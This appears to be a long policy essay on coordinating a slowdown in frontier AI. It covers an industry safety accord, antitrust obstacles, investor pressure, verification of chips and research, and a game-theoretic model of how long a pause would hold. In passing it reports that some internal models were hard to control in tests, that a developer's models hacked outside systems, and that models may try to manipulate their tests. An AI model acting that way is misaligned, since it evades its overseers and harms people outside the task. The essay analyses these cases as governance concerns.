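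A company could follow all four layers and still train stronger models as quickly as its chips allow. That helps explain why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This is Zuckerberg's position, and it leaves out the common limits in Amodei's second step.

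The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump was also considering a 10-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

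The accord could still help with a later slowdown. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they accepted that laws might eventually make the four layers compulsory. The outside auditors would provide some of the inspection that a slowdown needs, but the third layer seems to require only an occasional audit, which provides much less inspection than an evaluator who works on site.

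### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit so that recursive self-improvement never runs fully on its own, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. These last two measures go well beyond the accord. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei said it had taken other first steps toward following the framework voluntarily, which he hoped to formalize over time.

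He called a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe this. The point about authoritarian states is a good argument against a pause by democracies alone, but a much weaker one against a verified pause that China also observed, since then no state would be building advanced AI.

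Amodei also hopes that companies will copy each other's good practices without any agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that its rivals join both races. The method also seems poorly suited to slowing down, because a company that slows down alone, unlike one that adopts a new safety test, loses the lead that made others want to copy it.

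Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to keep such a promise alone. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision on November 18, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

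The accusation fairly describes what Anthropic does, but it is less clear that this behavior shows bad faith. In a stag hunt, a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would act the same way if it didn't trust its rivals to join.

### Grace's questions after eight months

Grace assumed in the first question that the four leaders wanted to pause. By mid-September all four had backed a slower pace, but Altman and Amodei both made clear that they did not mean stopping, so nobody has tested whether a joint decision to pause would fail. The four haven't announced a common limit on speed either.

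It has been hard to win over the other people whose agreement is needed. Zuckerberg and Huang signed only a document that did not address the speed of AI development, and the Trump administration has resisted giving the companies legal protection to coordinate. Grace's optimism about verification looks more justified. Two of the four companies accepted embedded evaluators within days of Amodei's proposal, although nobody has told the evaluators what pace to enforce.

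The questions about China's leader remain mostly unanswered because the companies have left dealing with him to their governments. He probably wants relief from American export controls on chips, but chief executives have no power to offer that, and Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls.

The four also have less freedom than Grace's post suggests. Hassabis works for Google, and Altman and Amodei depend on investors to pay for their compute. Grace asks what exactly the difficulty is, and there are at least four answers.

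### Nobody has defined the pace

Altman wants progress to be "slower than it otherwise could be". That is a sensible aim, but an agreement needs something that evaluators can measure, and nobody can observe how fast a company would otherwise have gone.

Release dates are the easiest to observe, but a company can keep its best models to itself. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Those models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to control in tests. Some staff think the problem is fixable, others want training to stop, and there is a debate about keeping future models internal.

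OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Customers would see that as a slowdown, but the unreleased models could still speed up AI research inside the company. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Companies could also agree to limit training compute, which is easier to count than ability, but better methods get more out of the same chips. If companies let their largest training runs at most double each year, and algorithms became three times as efficient in that time, their models would improve as if compute had grown sixfold. Test scores are closer to what people care about, but a company learns them only after it has trained the model.

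Recursive self-improvement is the development that worries OpenAI and Amodei most. OpenAI wants shared measures of progress toward it, and Amodei wants a speed limit on it. That progress is hard to measure, though, because a researcher and an AI system often produce a result together and nobody knows how to divide the credit.

An agreement could also require each company to convince outside evaluators that its current model was under control before it trained a stronger one. The pace would depend on how long that took, so the agreement wouldn't need a measure of speed. Amodei describes pacing in much the same way, as companies taking adequate time to make their models safe and outsiders confirming it. The hard part would be deciding what counts as adequate, especially when companies have billions of dollars of chips ready to use.

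A government could end the argument by choosing a definition and requiring every developer to report against it, just as tax authorities define income even though some economists disagree with the definition. But this would not make a poor measure good. Improving it takes research, which the employees asked the US government to support.

### Competition law

Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to an agreement to share safety tests, but an agreement to release better products more slowly closely resembles a limit on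 output.

About a week after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against the four developers, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally coordinated to slow AI down, potentially harming paying customers. The plaintiffs will need to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. But a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages, so even a weak suit gives lawyers a reason to keep rival executives apart.

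AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies could sincerely want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

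Their suspicion is reasonable, but a slowdown would not necessarily protect the leaders. A limit on the most capable models would give followers time to catch up, which was a common complaint about the 2023 letter. Expensive safety requirements for everyone would do more to protect large companies from small ones.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly opposed an exemption from antitrust law. Several recommended guidance from antitrust agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One worried about industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

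Another expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept the defense that competition itself was too dangerous, and AI companies would need a very similar defense for a slowdown pact.

A letter from the Justice Department would reassure companies that the department itself would not sue them, but it would not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Congress could protect the companies from both by passing a narrow exemption that has an expiry date and requires a government official to attend their discussions. There is some precedent from 2020, when the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, with a defense against antitrust claims.

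The government could also avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that each obey a law are not conspiring. Competition law is an obstacle to a private pact, but American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a public limit.

### Investors and planned share sales

Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Investors pay such prices because they expect much better models and much higher revenue. AI stocks fell after the chief executives called for a slowdown, and Martin warns that a decision that hurts these companies could affect the whole American economy.

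The companies' fundraising plans conflict with a slowdown. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and included a warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay suggests that he will make some sacrifice, but OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It would be hard to raise that much while promising to hold back the product.

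Investors fear that a company that slows down will lose customers to a rival, and that the whole industry will be worth less if it grows more slowly. A legal limit on every developer would remove the first fear. Governments could not remove the second, but they could reduce the loss by announcing limits well in advance and letting companies keep selling their existing models. Politicians might also find voters more willing than shareholders to accept a slowdown. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

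### A developer that stays out

By Epoch AI's estimates, the companies led by the four people in Grace's post used about 84 percent of the compute used by five leading American developers in December 2025, and Meta used the rest. A slowdown without Meta would still cover most American frontier development, but it would give Meta a chance to overtake everyone else.

In the stag hunt, doubt about a single company can matter a lot. Suppose a company thinks that each of the three rivals that backed a slowdown is 90 percent likely to keep to one, but that Meta is only 50 percent likely to. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four hold back is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36 percent. That is well below the 62 percent confidence that a party needed in the earlier two-country example if it put the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent. If Meta were as reliable as the others, the probability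 would rise to 66 percent, which is just enough. This calculation overstates the problem if Meta is too far behind to win, but the leaders can't be sure of that.

The other companies have few ways to make Meta join. If they all refused to do business with it, they would risk another antitrust case. Huang's opposition is a less direct obstacle, since Nvidia could not stop its customers from slowing down. But Nvidia earns more when they race, so it has a strong incentive to lobby against limits.

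A government could solve this problem more easily than the others. A federal law could bind every developer operating in the United States, whatever its chief executive thinks of pacing. It would not bind developers in China, and American companies would use that as an argument against it.

### Who should set the pace

Some critics think the companies should not be setting the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but says his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that hindered it. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside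 systems.

Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines for refusing would be severe. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticize it. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal.

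These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary evaluators, but not to reject evaluators altogether. Amodei also wants governments to require other companies to admit them, and his November essay says that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued. Rivals would want strict evaluators too. If OpenAI slowed down because Anthropic had promised to, it would want to know quickly if Anthropic broke the promise.

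A government could deal with most of Karpf's objections by employing the evaluators itself, paying them well, giving them a legal right of access, and making them wait before taking a job at a company they had inspected. It could charge the cost to the companies. The main federal supervisor of US national banks already uses government employees as examiners and gets most of its budget from fees on the banks.

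## How each side could check that the other complies

A government could learn a lot about its AI companies by putting its own examiners inside them, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the examiners' reports. Washington and Beijing would therefore each need to check the other, and the objection's third premise is that they can't.

Verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply, involves five tasks. Some could start tomorrow and others need years of research.

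| Task | What someone inspects | Who would do it | Does the means exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and data centers | Sales and ownership records | Companies and their governments | Yes |
| Confirm the declaration | Chips in their racks, factory output, satellite images, power use | International inspectors and intelligence agencies | Mostly, but remote tracking needs work |
| Check what large clusters do | Logs, code, network traffic | Inspectors on site, later with special hardware | Inspectors yes, hardware mostly no |
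| Check that restricted research has stopped | Staff, code, research plans | Auditors, software, intelligence agencies | Partly |
| Investigate suspicions | Any site, file or person | International inspectors with a warrant | Yes in other fields, untried in AI |

### Declaring and confirming the chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. To enforce these limits, the treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies but not ordinary computer users.

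The chip limit supports the thresholds by restricting how fast a training run can reach them. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in real training, so 16 of them perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, a run would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days and the upper one in about five years.

Each country would first declare its chips. Inspectors would then visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in their survey of the available methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous.

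Undeclared chips are a harder problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) separate three tasks: controlling chips already under monitoring, adding every new chip, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect that known methods could handle the first two today, legal and political obstacles aside. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication to installation, and governments could halt production if that failed.

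Finding hidden chips is the weak point in verification. Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is roughly the compute that Meta's laboratory used in December 2025, and it is a very loose upper limit on what somebody could hide.

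Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified data centers that hold about 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for large ones. Satellite images work well for finding large data centers, but smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on finding secret data centers. If tracking covered every new chip, investigators would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, though each year of untracked sales before then makes that search larger.

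### How well anyone tracks chips today

American export controls have been a practical test of chip tracking. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). If Epoch's smuggling estimate is about right, smugglers had brought compute equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s into China by the end of 2025, almost a year before Huang's testimony.

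Nvidia has announced a larger compliance program that includes Fleet Intelligence, a tool from 2025 that lets customers prove which chips they have and where they are. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Those chips are probably no more than a few percent of the world's stock. Nvidia will now require the tool for companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out its chips.

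Congress is considering a broader requirement, the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, written attestations or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called this "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report.

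The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a signature that only it can produce. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip over fiber takes at most five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Answers to several servers narrow the area further. A country could prove that its chips were roughly where it had declared them without giving an address. Scher and Thiergart caution that the method is only as good as the chip's resistance to tampering, which probably has to improve first.

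Some verification methods need less engineering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, and short-notice requests to return a randomly chosen chip. It recommends using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement might need.

Efforts to stop chip smuggling have a poor record, but China's government had no reason to help and the company checking the customers earned money from selling to them. An agreement would change both conditions, but it would not remove the chips that smugglers have already delivered. Those chips have unreliable paper trails, so American inspectors would depend heavily on China to declare them.

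### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the simplest way to control them is to switch them off and check that they stay off. But people would want to keep using existing AI systems during a slowdown, so inspectors would have to distinguish training new models from running finished ones (inference).

One approach resembles financial auditing. A data center logs everything its chips do, inspectors verify the log by re-running parts of it, and the operator shows that the unexplained time is too short for a banned training run. Suppose a mid-sized facility has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors verify 7 million of them, or 97 percent. At the speed assumed above, the other 200,000 chip-hours are enough for 2.9 × 10²³ operations. Inspectors could rule out a banned run that month, but not a run large enough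 to need approval. After four such months, the unverified computation would exceed the upper threshold, and inspectors could no longer rule out a banned run.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. In training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, while a model that answers users sends out little more than text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow connection to everything else could serve users efficiently but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

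A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

They consider verification "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. They also say that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research and development. Both can be true because people can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data center at any time need fewer monitoring devices, but the host country will find that access harder to accept.

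Koopmanschap and Barten are also optimistic about monitored facilities, largely because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines surprise inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's creators say that nobody can yet carry out audits at that level.

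Under pacing, inspectors would also have to measure how capable each new model was. Chips with a sealed computing area could let one country test another's model without seeing its weights. But existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state, and tests can't yet establish many important properties of a model.

### Why ideas are harder to observe than compute

Compute is easier to monitor than training methods because it takes up space and draws power, while a better method may be a few lines of code that one researcher can explain to another. But a treaty that controlled only compute would become less effective every year as better methods made it possible to train equally capable models with less compute.

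Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After four years, a developer would need 81 times less computation to reach the same capability, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² to block the same systems. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to a fifth of one chip. Governments can't inspect every gaming computer, so the treaty would have failed well before then. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion without assuming a particular rate. They argue that as dangerous systems require less compute, inspectors can still monitor declared chips, though at greater expense, but finding hidden facilities becomes intractable.

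Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), discusses how governments could check compliance with this ban but leaves open exactly what research it should cover.

Inspectors would have some advantages. Researchers have to test their ideas, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so advancing the frontier eventually takes enough chips to attract attention. There are probably only tens of thousands of relevant researchers, and most people and companies obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Even at 10 percent, if the yearly gain in efficiency shrank in proportion to effort, algorithms would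 become about 1.6 times as efficient in four years instead of 81 times.

However, violators could be hard to catch because some AI research needs little computing capacity. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers needed less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

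Scher lists 28 possible measures. The ones that governments could introduce fairly easily mostly depend on people:

- Whistleblowers could report secret projects in return for money or for asylum that includes their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- Inspectors could interview researchers and officials.
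- Intelligence agencies could watch for suspicious hiring or chip rentals.
- Several employees from different parts of a company could sign statements that no banned research was under way. This is cheap but would do little against a capable government.

Auditors could work full time on site at declared AI companies, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could search the companies' code for new training methods and report only what looked like a violation. Inspectors could also review the code for every training run on monitored chips. That wouldn't reveal a secret discovery, but it would make the discovery hard to use on any of the world's largest clusters. These automated checks need more development, partly because inspectors would have to know that they were reviewing all of the right code.

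Verification gets harder if AI systems do most of the research. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, so there would be fewer people to interview or to blow the whistle. But intrusive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer objections than intrusive monitoring of people, which, as Scher acknowledges, governments could abuse to suppress dissent or legitimate science.

Scher and colleagues believe their whole agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments implemented it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. In a later paper, Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. That uncertainty seems closer to the evidence on research, while the earlier paper's confidence is easier to defend for chips.

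### Investigating a suspicion

Routine checks will sometimes turn up something odd, such as a missing shipment or a defector's story. Inspectors then need the right to visit undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for banned AI research.

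Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, show how slow an investigation can be without such powers. Nvidia stopped selling chips to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. Mollman reports that Huang told the senators Megaspeed's staff seemed not to want the inspectors "to look at some of the boxes". Eighteen months after the sales stopped, Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department was still investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

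Nvidia could act on suspicion alone because a supplier can stop selling. Governments that suspected a breach would face a harder choice, because ending the agreement over a few closed boxes might be an overreaction, and waiting 18 months for proof could be worse. An agreement could partly avoid this problem by treating a refused inspection as a breach in itself.

### What inspectors would learn along the way

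Rivals might never allow inspections this thorough. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack it. If proof requires more openness than the state can safely allow, the two sides won't reach an agreement, even when both would save a great deal by not arming.

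After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to admit weapons inspectors, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. A government could reasonably conclude that weapons inspections also help its adversaries find targets to attack.

Checking compliance with an AI slowdown could expose secrets that a country wants to protect. A complete list of its data centers would help an enemy sabotage or bomb them. The same chips can serve a bank and an intelligence agency at different times, so an inspector who checks what they are doing may see military work. Model weights and training methods are also valuable secrets, and someone who copied them could use them immediately.

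Most proposals try to prove compliance while revealing less information. Inspectors could count chips without seeing any code, or accept an approximate location for the chips. Software could examine a company's code and report only whether the company broke the rules. Countries could re-run samples of each other's work in a data center that both considered secure, though Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster when the two sides have no processor they both trust. Someone would still have to work out from the recordings whether the cluster had complied.

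Each side would also worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. Designing it together might reduce that worry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification as one of the more suitable subjects for joint research.

How much an inspection reveals depends on what the inspectors check. Counting chips reveals fairly little, since satellite images and sales records already show where the largest sites are. Inspectors who checked research would learn the most, because they would see the ideas that companies and governments most want to hide. But an agreement that covered only chips would weaken the fastest as algorithms improved.

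### Comparison with emissions reporting

Compliance is in some ways easier to measure in climate agreements. Governments mostly calculate carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the amount of fuel a country burns by the fuel's carbon content. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, puts the uncertainty at about 5 percent for the world's fossil-fuel emissions and about 10 percent for China's. Larger errors do occur, as in 2015, when revised Chinese statistics showed that the country had been burning up to 17 percent more coal a year than its government had reported.

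The reports are also slow, with industrialized countries submitting their figures about 15 months after the end of the year they cover. Breaches of a ban can take longer to detect. Atmospheric measurements show that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, rose after 2012. Scientists published the finding in 2018 and a year later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

Inspectors could count declared AI chips far more exactly than anyone measures carbon emissions, and a camera could reveal the removal of a rack the same day. Undeclared chips would be harder to detect than undeclared emissions. Carbon dioxide from a hidden power plant still enters the atmosphere, where instruments can in principle detect it, but a hidden data center leaves no such global trace. Inspectors might therefore discover a breach within a day, after several years, or never.

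AI also leaves much less room for error. If a country understates its emissions by 5 percent for a few years, the climate hardly changes. One percent of the world's AI chips is about 200,000. If those were all H100s working together, they would need about 14 hours to perform as many operations as DeepSeek used to train R1. A slowdown would therefore need more accurate verification than climate policy has ever had, especially of undeclared chips.

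### Wagman's case for a pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks the U.S. and Chinese governments could make an agreement anyway. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes what amounts to a stag hunt, in which each country needs enough confidence that the other is holding back. That confidence does not have to come from goodwill or shared values. The two governments disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI, but neither gains if AI systems escape control or help someone cause a biological catastrophe.

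She would have governments agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached it. Her examples include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual increases in the use of chips. Since perfect verification is impossible, she wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better strategy.

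This is a sensible standard, and agreeing on warning signs avoids the need to define a normal pace of progress. But of the three signs, only growth in chip use is likely to be visible from outside a company. The other two would appear in internal records and tests, so Wagman's pact would need inspectors in the places that governments and companies least want to open. The governments would also have to trust the inspectors and their instruments, even if they didn't trust each other.

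In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, published in May, Wagman (2026) proposed making violations costly by governing AI along the lines of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members assess one another's compliance and publish lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks wary of dealing with those countries. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that countries on the less severe list lose capital inflows worth 7.6 percent of their GDP on average.

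That kind of pressure might work well on a third country that wanted to host a forbidden project. It would work less well on the United States or China, which are large enough to ignore being put on a list, so keeping each of them in compliance would depend mainly on how the other could respond to a violation.

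## How long an agreement would hold before cheating pays

A government that catches its rival cheating can restart its own AI development, but restarting helps only if it still has time to stay ahead. The objection's fourth premise is that it would not have time. The response window, the time a party has to act on a secret advance before the advance becomes decisive, also tends to shrink as a pause goes on.

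Suppose two countries stop improving their AI but keep building data centers to serve customers. Two years later, the gap in capability between their systems is the same, but the country that is behind has many more chips. If it secretly resumes development, it will reach the leader's frozen level much sooner than it could have at the start. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough in the first month of the pause but too slow a year later.

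Gan builds this into a model that gives a date after which the two countries would no longer keep to a pause voluntarily.

### How fast a follower catches up

Capability in Gan's model runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The speed of progress is proportional to current AI's usefulness for research times the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the speed. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, so research at a given level of capability gets twice as fast each year.

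The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × gap

At the start, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Because the follower runs out of things to copy as it nears a leader that has stopped, the leader stays ahead for longer than its original lead. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be the lead multiplied by

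(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the multiplier is about 2, and a six-month lead lasts 12 months.

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from estimates in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The paper put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then chose the diffusion rate to fit these two figures. The estimate of the lead agrees well with measured lags, but nobody can check the catch-up estimate because no leader has ever stopped.

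During a pause, the follower's potential research speed doubles every year. If it starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, 5.74.

### What deterrence costs

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other does not respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would cheat.

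If inspectors find the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. If the chance of finding it in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when p is about 32 percent.

Inspectors need at least that 32 percent chance of discovering a breach within the response window. If they discover an ongoing breach at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of a discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m × w must be at least 0.383. That requires an average of at least one discovery every 31 months for a 12-month window, or one every 15 months for a 5.74-month window.

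Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the monitoring cost to each country at 27 × m, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable window is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
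|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would end up with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

This deterrence is weak, because if the chance of discovery is only 32 percent, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. I doubt many presidents would stake their country's security on those odds. To hold a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent, each country would lose 5.2 points even in the first month, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

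### What moves the date

The two countries could make the agreement last longer by committing to the same safety research and checking that both do it. Without this commitment, Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the follower matches the leader, the pause is safer and so more valuable, which makes cheating less tempting and justifies spending more on monitoring. In Gan's simulations, matching cuts the probability of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, and a cut of that size would keep cooperation going until month 25.5.

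| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
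| Leader would get 60 percent of the control in a race, not half | 2.9 |
| AI development would take 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |

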